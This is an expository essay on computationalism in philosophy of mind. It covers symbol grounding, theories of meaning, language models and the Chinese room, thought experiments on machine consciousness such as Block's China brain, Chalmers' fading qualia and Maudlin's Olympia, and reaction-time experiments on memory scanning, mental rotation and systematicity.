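Even someone who rejects Searle's argument needs an account of what gives symbols their meaning. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, illustrates the difficulty with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who used it to learn Chinese as a second language would go from one meaningless string to another. Codebreakers have managed something like this with ancient languages, but only because they already had a language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn a *first* language this way, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind has to do this.

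Harnad proposed building some symbols out of perception. A system would first form inner copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, which are enough to judge whether two views are alike. These copies can't determine whether something is a horse, because they blend into one another, so the system also has to learn which features separate horses from the things it might confuse with them. A connectionist network could do this learning. The name "horse" then attaches to whatever has those features. Once some names are grounded this way, the system can learn others from descriptions. If it can recognise horses and stripes, it could learn "zebra" without ever seeing one. Harnad warned against treating the connection with the world as something to add at the end, because he thought that picking out what a symbol refers to was nearly the whole problem of cognition.

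Philosophers who explain meaning by causes start from the fact that some states carry information about others, as a tree's rings carry information about its age. But thoughts, unlike tree rings, can be mistaken. If a cow on a dark night causes someone to think "horse", a theory that equated meaning with cause would imply that the thought meant "horse or cow" and was therefore true. Dretske's solution was that a state means "horse" if learning or natural selection gave it its present role because it indicated horses. Fodor proposed that cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, while horses would still cause them if cows did not.

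Neither solution has won general acceptance. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* uses a standard example, a frog that snaps at any small dark thing that moves. The frog's inner state could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", and no causal relation singles out one of these.

These theories support Searle's premise that form is not enough for meaning. Putnam imagined a planet like ours except that another liquid takes the place of water. He argued that its inhabitants' word "water" would refer to that liquid, and Tyler Burge extended the point to their thoughts, so two people alike inside could have different thoughts. But the theories don't support Searle's view that meaning depends on biochemistry, because a computer's state could have the right causes or history just as a brain's could. Dretske thought that most machines lack that history, but his account seems to allow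 a machine to acquire it by learning.

### Whether meaning is part of the computation

Most computationalists accept Searle's premise that computation is purely formal. This creates a problem for them, because if the shapes of symbols alone determine each step of a computation, what the symbols mean seems to have no effect. Some philosophers, including Christopher Peacocke, Oron Shagrir and Michael Rescorla, therefore reject the premise. They hold, in different versions, that at least some computations are defined partly by what their states represent.

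Depth perception is a good example. The two eyes see a nearby point in slightly different directions. With eyes 6.5 centimetres apart, the difference is about 3.7 degrees for a point one metre straight ahead and about 1.9 degrees at two metres, so half the difference means roughly twice the distance. Vision scientists describe a process that starts with this difference, called disparity, and ends with an estimate of depth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computationalism, Burge argues that the science of perception identifies states in this way, by the shapes, sizes and colours they represent, and makes no significant use of formal symbols. Peacocke adds that the fact to be explained is already about the world. An explanation that mentioned only numbers would not tell us how somebody sees that a cup is two metres away.

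Shagrir's argument uses a component with two inputs and one output, each of which can have a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If we count only high as 1, the component computes "and". If we count both middle and high as 1, it computes "or". Both groupings fit its behavior, so an engineer could not choose between them by testing it. Shagrir concludes that which computation counts depends on what the voltages represent. A defender of the mechanistic account can reply, as with Lerchner's voltages, that the next component determines the grouping, whatever the voltages represent.

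Shagrir's view also has a price, which Colombo states: if the brain turned out to contain no representations, it would not compute at all.

Egan takes the opposite view. She argues that a computational theory of vision describes a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes, and that the only content essential to the theory is mathematical, with the mechanism's inputs and outputs standing for numbers. In a theory of reaching, for example, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. A sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure, given the distance and direction of both the ship and the treasure from port. When scientists say that a state represents depth or the edge of an object, they are adding what Egan calls an intentional gloss, which shows readers how the mathematics relates to the ability they wanted to understand.

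Egan imagines a mechanism, Visua, that computes depth from disparity and whose states correlate with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism has states that correlate with shadows, which are useful for seeing there. The two mechanisms compute the same function in the same way. An author who wants to sell one textbook on both planets has to say that the states represent "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. Readers on Earth dislike the new edition because they wanted to know how they see edges. Egan concludes that theorists choose contents to suit an audience, while the theory itself stays the same.

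Egan is right that the same mathematics can serve different ends, and her view explains why vision science makes progress without an agreed theory of meaning. Her account of error is less convincing. In dim light Visua may treat a shadow as an edge. According to Egan, it is still computing its usual function and is mistaken only relative to the ability the theorist set out to explain. But an animal that takes a ledge for a shadow and falls has made a mistake whether or not any theorist is interested in it.

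Neither side of this dispute gives computationalists a full answer to Searle. If computation is defined partly by meaning, carrying out the right computation may guarantee meaning, but using computation to explain meaning is circular. If Egan is right, computational theories can explain a great deal, but they leave the origin of meaning for another theory to explain.

### Language models

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room because he considered a program that could converse like a person to be science fiction. Large language models have removed that objection. Training on enormous amounts of text set the strengths of their connections, whereas Schank's program answered by following rules that people wrote.

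Searle's argument applies unchanged to language models. A model produces its reply through a great many multiplications and additions, which a person could in principle do by hand without learning what the reply meant. A model with 100 billion connection strengths needs roughly that many multiplications for each word or part of a word, which would take a clerk about 3,000 years at one a second. The systems reply also applies unchanged, and the 3,000-year figure strengthens the Churchlands' point that we have no reliable intuitions about processes at such speeds.

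The symbol grounding problem has become more pressing because some models have learned from text alone, much like someone learning from Harnad's dictionary. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no system can learn meaning from form alone. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages, and then impersonates one of them. They predicted that it would fail when the other islander needed help with something new, such as fighting off a bear. Language models now handle many requests of that kind, so the predicted failure is no longer good evidence for the conclusion. But the conclusion does not depend on the prediction, since Searle's argument already assumes that the man's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

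Using a causal theory of meaning like Dretske's, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière replied in 2023 that some language models may already have meaningful states. People in contact with the world wrote the training text, and training that rewards true answers can give a model's inner states the role of tracking facts. On their view, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. This is a serious answer to Harnad, but it depends on the theory of meaning behind it.

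A chatbot's answers about itself are not good evidence of whether it understands, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves. Cole asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it understood English words, and it answered yes. When he asked about Searle's argument, it answered that it did not truly understand meaning. He took the contradiction to show that such systems were not yet passing for human.

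### What remains for computation to explain

Searle thought that the room counted against the explanatory claim too. He understands English but does not understand Chinese even when he runs the program, so programs seem to have nothing to do with understanding. But he admitted that he had not demonstrated this, and called it "an empirical possibility" that a program plays some part in understanding. The inference would be bad in any case, because a program could help explain understanding without being enough to produce it, just as oxygen helps explain every ordinary fire but is not enough to start one.

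In his 1980 response to Searle, Fodor agreed that running the same program as the brain is not enough for having beliefs, since beliefs also need the right connections with the world. He still held that mental processes are operations on symbols, on the grounds that there was considerable evidence for this and Searle had no other explanation. Computationalists who take this position may need to give up only the hope that computation alone will explain why thoughts are about anything. They can still use computation to explain how people parse a sentence, judge a distance or draw a conclusion. Searle proposed that the brain produces meaning as other tissues produce milk or sugar, but he did not identify the chemical process responsible, so psychologists cannot yet use his proposal in place of a computational model of any of these abilities.

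## Thought experiments about conscious experience

Searle's Chinese room concerns understanding, but a similar thought experiment could concern pain. A man in a room would carry out by hand the computation that supposedly produces a toothache, and nobody would expect his own tooth to start hurting. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, points out that a computationalist can give the systems reply here too, and say that the pain belongs to a second subject. The toothache is still a harder case for the computationalist, because it is something a person feels, whereas understanding Chinese shows largely in what a person can do.

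Philosophers call the felt side of mental life phenomenal consciousness. In Thomas Nagel's phrase, a creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature. Qualia are the particular qualities of experience, such as the way pain feels or the way red looks.

Phenomenal consciousness is a special problem for computationalism because a computation requires so little of the thing that carries it out. Maudlin contrasts computation with a valve lifter, Fodor's example of something we define by its job. A valve lifter can be made of many materials but has to be strong enough to lift a valve, whereas a computation needs only enough distinguishable states, connected in the right way. Computational functionalists therefore have to accept that a network of water pipes with the right organisation would have toothaches. Someone who identifies pain with activity in certain nerve cells cannot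 explain why that activity hurts either, but does not have to accept that pipes could feel pain. *Computers, meaning, and consciousness*, a December 2025 paper that rejects computational functionalism, describes it as the basis of most current theories of consciousness.

### A nation organised as one brain

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block tried to show how implausible this commitment is. He first imagined a body that looks human but has a head full of little men. Nerves from the sense organs switch on lights inside the head, and buttons operate the nerves that move the muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state of a machine table that describes you. Each man has one job, such as pressing button 191 and changing the card to M if the card reads G and light 17 comes on.

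In the second version, the government of China gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and a job of this kind for an hour. Satellites display the card, and the radios link everybody to an artificial body. For that hour the nation implements the table, so it has your functional organisation. If pain is a state in the table, the nation can be in pain. Block thought there was at least an initial reason to doubt that the nation would feel anything, and therefore to doubt that pain is such a state. He called this the Absent Qualia Argument.

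Some readers object that the nation would be far too slow. Block answered that we might meet intelligent beings with whom we could talk only through time-lapse films. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that an adequate copy of a mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 little men, a crowd too large to comprehend, so our intuitions about it are worthless. But the number is that large only if each man handles one entry in a table whose states have no parts. If each person stood in for one neuron, about 100 billion would be enough.

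Block knew that intuition was weak evidence on this question. He wrote that no physical mechanism seems a likely place for experience, and that a brain seems the least likely of all. He gave two reasons for being more doubtful about experience in crowds than in brains. We know from our own case that brains have experiences, and the best explanation of the artificial body's screams is that somebody designed the body to copy ours. These reasons support the claim that we would have no good evidence of pain in the nation, but not the claim that it feels none.

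He also described people smaller than electrons who fly tiny spaceships to imitate the particles of ordinary matter. After some years of eating food made of this matter, a traveller would consist mostly of spaceships. Block thought the traveller would still feel pain, since the synapses would work as before. So the reason to doubt that the nation is conscious is that it copies a machine table and need not work like a nervous system, not that it has people inside. This leaves open whether a copy that follows the brain neuron by neuron would be conscious.

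### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle of organisational invariance. If a system has experiences, then anything with the same functional organisation, in fine enough detail, has experiences of exactly the same kind. "Fine enough" means detailed enough to settle everything the system is disposed to do, and for brains the level of neurons is probably sufficient. His first argument assumes the opposite and looks for trouble:

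1. Suppose that a silicon copy of you, with a chip in place of each neuron, has no experience.
2. Imagine a series of beings between you and the copy. In the first, one chip replaces one neuron and responds to every input as the neuron would have done. In the next, chips replace two neurons, and so on. All of these beings behave exactly as you do.
3. Somewhere in the series experience disappears, either suddenly or gradually.
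4. If it goes suddenly, a change to one neuron, or even to a few molecules, switches off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it goes gradually, somewhere in the middle is a being, Joe, whose experience has faded. At a basketball game Joe sees dull pink where you see bright red, and has a slight twinge where you have a throbbing headache. But he talks about the vivid uniforms and his terrible headache, and he believes what he says.
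6. Joe is rational and nothing in his thinking is impaired, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. This is so implausible that we should reject the supposition in step 1.

Searle had imagined a different middle stage of the replacement, in which the patient realises he is going blind but hears his own voice say "I see a red object in front of me". Chalmers answers that the patient's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the replacement, so nothing in his brain could constitute his horror at going blind.

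The same reasoning applies to Block's crowd. We can replace the neurons with tiny people, then have fewer and fewer people do the work, keeping records on paper, until one person does everything. This setup is close to Searle's room. Chalmers concludes that the experience would survive, but that it would not be that person's experience.

The second argument concerns a silicon copy that sees blue where you see red. If your brain were replaced in ten stages, at least one stage would have to make a noticeable difference to experience, because ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from red to blue. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth of your brain beside the original, with a switch between them. Each flip of the switch would then change the colour of the apple on your desk in your experience while you looked straight at it. Yet you would notice nothing, because your organisation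 would be the same either way. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case. He adds that the molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons go on doing the same job. If experience depended on such details, our own qualia might be changing now without our noticing.

Chalmers says we have good reason to think the laws of nature rule out fading and dancing qualia, but he does not say they are contradictory. He also does not claim to have explained experience. On his view, which he calls nonreductive functionalism, organisation determines experience, but experience may still be something over and above organisation.

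### Premises a critic can deny

Some critics doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, cites Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement chip would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Chalmers had anticipated this kind of objection to his principle that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. He argued that if silicon cannot copy the brain's organisation, there is no silicon copy to serve as a counterexample. This reply saves the principle but makes it less useful to anyone who hopes for conscious machines. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is consistent with our laws of nature ruling out conscious systems that are not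 made of brain cells.

Others question step 4. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez warned in 2024, in an abstract listed on PhilArchive, that philosophers too readily assume that abrupt changes need abrupt causes. For example, a ruler pressed gradually harder from both ends stays straight and then suddenly buckles. Chalmers replies to such examples that even a quick change passes through intermediate stages, and a being at one of those stages would be in Joe's position. But a critic might find Joe much easier to accept if he exists for only a few neuron replacements in the series.

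The most disputed premise is that a rational, attentive being cannot be badly wrong about its own experience. Block thinks it begs the question, because anyone who believes that experience depends on the brain's material expects experience to change during the replacement. Seth adds that experience can change without the subject experiencing the change. People do overlook large changes in what they see, though Chalmers would point out that they are usually attending to something else. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if a replaced circuit sends the front of the brain exactly the same signal as before, it is not absurd that introspection would miss a real difference in experience.

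This is a serious weakness in the argument, because the process that produces Joe's judgements is, by design, the same as the one that produces the silicon copy's. A sceptic who gives no weight to the copy's claim to see red has no obvious reason to give weight to Joe's. Chalmers suggests that if surgeons installed the switch in his own head, his report that nothing had changed would be evidence that is hard to dispute. But both sides predict that report, so it could not favour either. Critics who deny the premise still have to accept that our beliefs about our experiences would be the same whatever those experiences were like, which makes it hard to say how we know about them.

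### A toothache that depends on idle machinery

Maudlin's argument does not rely on the feeling that pipes or crowds are the wrong sort of thing to be conscious. He grants that they might be. He even grants that a machine that takes one step every thousand years might have a toothache lasting billions of years, which he finds odd but no objection. He argues instead that three claims cannot all be true:

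- Experience at a given time depends only on the physical activity going on at that time.
- Any machine that runs a certain program on a certain tape has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
- Nothing has that experience without performing some non-trivial computation.

Maudlin starts with a Turing machine, Klara, that runs a program supposed to produce the experience of a toothache. Her tape is a row of water troughs, with full and empty as the two symbols. He rearranges the troughs so that, on one particular run, Klara would move along the row from left to right. Where she would have to return to a trough, he adds a duplicate and connects the two with a pipe. He can then replace Klara with a moving arm that fills and empties the same troughs she would have. The arm's movements do not depend on what the troughs contain, so it is not running the program.

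To restore the program, Maudlin puts a copy of Klara beside each trough. Each copy has a block of wood in its gears, which freezes it in the state Klara would have reached there. A chain connects the block to a float in the trough. If a trough held something unexpected, its float would move and pull out the block, and that copy would take over. The whole machine, Olympia, would respond correctly to any tape, so it runs the program. But on the original tape no float moves, and every copy of Klara stays still.

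Olympia has a toothache according to the second claim, and the arm alone has none according to the third. But the physical activity is the same in both, so according to the first claim they cannot differ. Smaller changes raise the same problem. Someone could slip a thin piece of metal between the frozen gears, without touching them, so that the copies would jam if released. Or the chains could rust until they would snap if a float pulled them. In either case the toothache would have to vanish, even though the machine's activity would be the same. Maudlin also describes two recordings of a brain that show every neuron firing in exactly the same pattern, but between the recordings someone cut a connection that was not in use. A computationalist has to allow that the person may have been conscious only during the first recording.

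Maudlin uses a pinball machine to argue that a difference in what *would* happen need not be a difference in physical activity. If we remove pins that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, although it would have behaved differently after a different launch. Valerie Hardcastle replied in *Conscious Computations* (1993) that Maudlin had confused an algorithm for computing something with the actual computations. This distinction allows a computationalist to tie experience to the steps that actually occur, so that the idle copies of Klara make no difference. But then an arm following a fixed route may have a toothache, and most computationalists brought in unused alternatives to exclude cases like that.

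### Replaying a brain's activity

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, present a version of the problem that is closer to laboratory practice. They simulated a subject with two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Green light turns on both nodes and all five neurons fire, while red or blue light turns on only one node and one neuron fires. They recorded each neuron's voltage under green light, then played the recordings back into the same neurons.

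The replay used a simulated voltage clamp, a standard laboratory device that compares a neuron's voltage with a set value and injects current only if the two differ. With no light, the clamp supplied all the missing input. With red light, it supplied only the part that the second node would have provided. With green light, the neurons already matched the recording, so the clamp injected no current.

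| Light | Clamp | Current from the clamp | Neurons that fire | Would another light change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | off | none | all five | yes |
| Red | off | none | one | yes |
| Red | on, set to the green recording | replaces the missing input | all five | no |
| Green | on, set to the green recording | none | all five | no |

The first and last rows describe identical activity, with the same neurons causing one another to fire. But in the last row, the clamp would have forced the same result whatever the light. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a counterfactual eraser because it removes only the different responses the neurons would have given to other light. Those possible responses are part of what makes the activity a computation of colour.

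The simulation adds no new evidence about consciousness, because nobody supposes that five model neurons see green and the result follows from how a clamp works. It shows that the device in the thought experiment is physically ordinary. The thought experiment puts such a clamp on every neuron of a person who is looking at a green light. If a computationalist says that the person no longer sees green, then a device that does nothing to the brain can take away experience. If the computationalist says that the person still sees green, then what the neurons would have done with other inputs does not matter, and it becomes hard to deny experience in replays where the clamp overwrites everything and the neurons no longer affect one another. An earlier thought experiment by the same three researchers extends this to neurons scattered far apart, each following its own recording. Anyone who says there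 is experience in that case has accepted that the trace of a run is enough for experience, which is the premise Bishop needs for his argument that rocks would be conscious.

A computationalist has at least three replies. The first is that the clamp is not part of the system whose experience is in question. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it would not break if dropped. In the same way, the neurons may keep their own dispositions even though the clamp would override them. Gidon and colleagues answer that the clamp has changed the organisation, because different lights no longer lead to different states. Who is right depends on where the system ends, and computationalists have no agreed way to decide that. The first reply also works less well for Olympia's rusting chains, because the rust changes the machine itself.

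The second reply is to accept the odd result and hold that experience depends on what a system could do as well as on what it does. According to Gidon and colleagues, integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself, also implies this. On that theory, even a brain whose neurons are all silent could be highly conscious.

According to the third reply, experience depends on the actual pattern of causes among the neurons. On this view, the clamped brain is conscious and the scattered neurons are not, as most people would expect. Maudlin prefers something like this view, and says his argument doesn't rule out a conscious brain made of silicon or water pipes. But the view conflicts with the claim that running the right program is enough for consciousness, because Olympia runs the program and lacks the pattern. The replay argument is therefore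 strongest against versions of the computational theory on which computation alone determines what a system feels.

### Whether experience needs life

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. As part of his case, he argues that people expect conscious machines because they conflate intelligence with consciousness and because language makes machines seem human. He also argues that brains lack the clean division between software and hardware that lets a program move from one computer to another, so what brains do may be inseparable from what they are made of. A simulation of a brain would then be conscious only if computation were enough for consciousness, which is the point in dispute.

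Seth's positive case starts from predictive processing, the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. He extends this to signals from inside the body, which the brain predicts mainly to keep blood pressure, temperature and the like within safe limits. On this view, emotions and moods are how that regulation feels, and all other experience depends on it. Since living cells also constantly regulate and rebuild themselves, Seth sees no level at which the mind stops depending on life. He says his arguments do not disprove computational functionalism, and he thinks it becomes more plausible that artefacts could be conscious as they become more like brains or living things.

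Some published replies accept Seth's conclusion more readily than his argument for it. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes biological naturalism but calls the reliance on predictive processing "probably a wrong turn". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth lists may not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine could have them, and being alive would not separate systems that can be conscious from those that cannot. Another reply, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of living and engineered material and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, and concludes that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what can be conscious.

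Schwitzgebel raises a deeper difficulty for biological naturalism in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* He imagines two systems that both learn flexibly, use language, cooperate and pursue long-term goals, although only one is conscious. Biological naturalists who think this is possible have to say that consciousness plays no important part in any of those abilities. Those who think it is impossible have to predict that non-living machines will always lack some of the abilities, and that prediction gets riskier as machines improve. Seth leaves room for both positions, since he allows that some forms of intelligence may be out of reach of computers. But only the second position allows biological naturalism to be tested by what machines can do.

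Jaan Aru, one of the researchers behind the replay argument, takes a middle position with Borjan Milinkovic in a 2026 paper on biological computationalism. They accept that conscious brains compute, but think they compute differently from digital computers. Brains mix discrete events with continuous change, their small-scale and large-scale processes are inseparable, and the need to save energy shapes both. This position keeps the explanatory claim but rejects the sufficiency claim for ordinary programs. Aru and Milinkovic have not yet explained why these features should determine whether a brain feels anything, and not just how efficient it is.

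Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, endorse computational functionalism and criticise only how people apply it. Many researchers judge whether a machine is conscious by looking inside it for the computations that a theory associates with human consciousness. Palminteri and Wu accept that finding these computations would be enough, but they deny that it is necessary, since nobody knows for certain which computations matter and large language models are too opaque to search. They would attribute consciousness to a system whenever doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour, as psychologists do with other hidden processes. This is a workable rule for scientists, but it sets aside the question that Block and Maudlin asked and does not explain why a toothache hurts.

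### Whether a theory of thinking has to explain experience

If computation does not explain experience, a computationalist can say that it was never meant to. Turing took this position in 1950. In a passage that Seth quotes, he admitted that there was a mystery about consciousness but did not think anyone had to solve it before asking whether machines can think. Maudlin sees why this answer is attractive. A toothache occurs at a particular time, so it seems to depend on what is happening then. Intelligence and understanding are more like abilities, which depend on what someone would do in other circumstances. Olympia's idle copies may therefore matter to her intelligence even if they cannot matter to her pain.

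Maudlin nevertheless thinks this concedes too much. If Olympia ran a program that solves a problem, she would solve it intelligently when the copies of Klara were ready to run, but stupidly when pieces of metal blocked their gears. Her movements, and the reasons for them, would be the same in both cases. He finds this nearly as absurd as the vanishing toothache, since people exercise their intelligence in particular acts.

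The comparison is weaker than he suggests. A student who has memorised a proof and a student who understands it may write the same lines. A teacher who calls only the second student's work intelligent is relying on what each would do with a different problem. Unlike judgements about pain, judgements about ability often depend on unused capacities in this way. So a computationalist can concede that pain is not computational and still hold that problem-solving is.

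Maudlin mentions a second objection in a note. In one sense of "understanding", only a conscious being understands anything, and if thinking requires that kind of understanding, a theory that leaves out experience also leaves out thinking. He says that even pondering the fact that ice is made of water feels like something. Perception is even harder to separate from experience. A computational theory of colour vision can explain why people confuse certain shades and why a grey patch looks greenish beside a red one, which are facts about how things look. Such a theory explains the similarities and differences among colour experiences but leaves open why there is any experience at all.

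Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness, as philosophers describe it, does not exist, and that the only thing left to explain is why people are so sure it does. Computationalism is well suited to this task, which concerns beliefs and reports. Everyone else can restrict the theory to what people can do and still hold that computation explains reasoning, language and much of perception. This restriction does not protect the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind, because if feeling pain is part of having a mind, that claim implies that the right computation is also enough for pain.

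## Experiments on behaviour

Computationalists who set conscious experience aside still have to show that people compute when they remember, reason and see. Psychologists cannot observe these processes directly, so they time them. If a mental process consists of steps, a task that needs more steps should take longer, and the way the time increases may reveal what the steps are.

### Timing a thought

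*High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) applied this idea to short-term memory. Eight students memorised a series of one to six digits. Two seconds later they saw a test digit, and pulled one lever if it belonged to the series and another if it did not. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials, so the useful measure was their speed. The average response took about 397 milliseconds plus 38 milliseconds for every digit in memory, and this straight line accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variation in the averages. In a second experiment people used the same memorised set for many trials, and each extra digit again added 38 milliseconds.

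Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, at 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as anyone can say digits silently. The fixed 397 milliseconds covers everything that does not depend on the number of digits, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand.

Sternberg's results also suggested that the search runs to the end even after it has found the digit, which people would be unlikely to guess by introspection. If people stopped searching when they found a match, "yes" answers would take only (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average with s digits in memory, and the line for "yes" answers would be half as steep as the line for "no" answers. The two lines were about equally steep. He pointed out that searching to the end need not be wasteful, because if checking for a match is slow compared with scanning, it is quicker to check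 once at the end.

The table uses his figures to show what four different processes predict for "yes" answers, in milliseconds.

| Digits in memory | One at a time, to the end | One at a time, stopping at a match | All at once, each at full speed | All at once, sharing a fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 435 | 435 | 435 |
| 2 | 473 | 454 | 435 | 473 |
| 4 | 549 | 492 | 435 | 549 |
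| 6 | 625 | 530 | 435 | 625 |

Five years later, Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, timed a process that looks much less like a search through a list. Eight adults each judged 1,600 pairs of line drawings of arm-like objects, built from ten cubes with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the objects differed only in orientation, by up to 180 degrees. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so people could not answer by spotting a feature that only one of them had.

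For pairs with the same shape, response time rose in a straight line with the angle between the two objects, from about one second when the orientations matched to between four and six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. The average rate was about 60 degrees a second. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning the flat picture, although it changes the drawing in complicated ways. This suggests that people work with the three-dimensional shape rather than compare the lines on the page. All eight participants said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other.

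Both results suited computationalists, because they seemed to measure purely internal events that behaviourists had declined to discuss.

### Different steps that take the same time

The last column of the table is identical to the first, though it describes a different process. If the mind compares all the digits at once but has a fixed capacity to share among them, six comparisons each run at a sixth of the speed and finish together after six times as long as one would take alone. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, complained that psychologists were still reading rising straight lines as proof of one-at-a-time processing, about two decades after he and others had shown that parallel models could mimic them. Sternberg had ruled out parallel comparisons that do not slow one another down, even if the time each one takes varies randomly, but he had not ruled out comparisons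 that compete for capacity. A rising line mainly shows that capacity is limited, while a flat line strongly suggests that the mind makes the comparisons in parallel.

Townsend recommended several better tests of whether processes run one after the other or side by side. In one, the experimenter finds two manipulations that each slow down a different process. Suppose that two processes take 100 milliseconds each and that each manipulation adds 50. If one process follows the other, the total is 200 milliseconds, 250 with one manipulation and 300 with both. If they run side by side and the person waits for both to finish, the total is 100 milliseconds, 150 with one manipulation and still 150 with both. Real times vary from trial to trial, so in practice the second manipulation adds a smaller delay in the side-by-side case instead of none. The test assumes that each manipulation affects only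 one process, which needs its own evidence.

According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, a page for students, Sternberg reviewed the evidence in 2016 and still thought an exhaustive one-at-a-time search was the best explanation.

Mental rotation produced a similar dispute, this time about the form of the inner representation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Shepard took the results as evidence of an analogue process that is spatial in itself. But a digital program could store the positions of the ten cubes as numbers, turn them all by one degree, compare the result with the other object, and repeat. Its response times would also increase linearly with the angle. The result does count against a program that calculates the whole turn in one step, which would take the same time for every angle. Lynn Cooper strengthened this point in 1976 by interrupting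 people partway through an imagined rotation with a picture of the shape. They responded fastest when the picture appeared at the angle they should have reached by then, and more slowly the further it was from that angle. This is good evidence of intermediate stages, but very small steps would produce the same results as smooth motion.

Zenon Pylyshyn suggested that people use their knowledge of how real objects turn to set the pace of their imagining. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson gave a general reason to expect such disputes to remain unresolved. A theory of imagery pairs a kind of representation with processes that act on it, and a rival with a different kind of representation can usually make the same predictions if its processes are adjusted. The adjusted theory may be contrived, which is a reason to prefer the other, but response times alone will not show which is right.

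### Whether people think systematically

Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to connectionism relies on facts about which thoughts people can have, rather than how long they take to think them. Mental abilities come in related groups, so someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and nobody learns a first language one sentence at a time. Related thoughts in a classical system share their parts and rules, but a connectionist network can have a unit for one thought and none for the other. They concluded that classical theory explains why abilities come in related groups, while connectionism at best allows it.

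Connectionists such as Paul Smolensky replied that a network can spread a thought over many units while keeping its parts recoverable. Kenneth Aizawa argued that classical theory doesn't guarantee systematicity either, because a set of symbol rules could permit JOHN LOVES MARY and forbid MARY LOVES JOHN. How systematic people are and whether a network can match them remain empirical questions.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested both in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023). They taught 25 people an artificial language from 14 examples. "Dax", for instance, meant a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Lug fep" meant three blue circles, and "lug blicket wif" meant a blue, a green and a blue. "Zup" appeared only on its own, with a yellow circle. People then had to respond to new instructions such as "zup fep", which is easy for anyone who has worked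 out that "fep" means "three times". Their answers were exactly right about 81 per cent of the time, and about 73 per cent when the correct answer was longer than any they had seen. Many of the mistakes followed a pattern, such as some people giving one circle for each word.

Lake and Baroni then trained a standard network on 100,000 small tasks of this sort, each with a new artificial grammar, and included the kinds of mistakes people make in the training. On the test that people had taken, the network was right about 82 per cent of the time, and about 78 per cent on the longer answers. It also made mistakes similar to people's.

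Lake and Baroni's network has no built-in symbols, yet it was as systematic as people on this task, which refutes any claim that networks cannot be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the narrower claim that nothing in a network's design makes it systematic. Lake and Baroni's network became systematic because they trained it to be, and it still failed on two standard tests when the correct answers were longer or more deeply nested than those in its training. Children may also become systematic through practice, but the experiment does not show that they do.

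Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defend the classical side in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They define a language of thought by six properties that tend to occur together. Its representations have separable parts, keep an item distinct from the role it plays, attribute properties to things, include logical words such as "not" and "or", serve many kinds of inference, and are abstract. They then look for these properties in mental processes far removed from deliberate reasoning.

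Some evidence comes from experiments on how people track objects moving on a screen. People recognise an item faster if it reappears on the object that carried it earlier, even if it first appeared as a printed word and returns as a picture of the same thing. The visual system's record of the object therefore seems to hold something more abstract than an image. People may also forget an object's colour but remember its tilt, as they might if the record had separate parts.

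They also cite evidence of logical reasoning in creatures with little or no language. In one experiment, a researcher hides a sticker in one of two cups and another sticker in one of two other cups, then shows that one cup in the first pair is empty. The other cup in that pair must hold a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has an even chance of holding one. Three-year-olds tend to choose the certain cup, as if reasoning "A or B; not A; so B", and a grey parrot has also done so. Two-and-a-half-year-olds do not reliably succeed.

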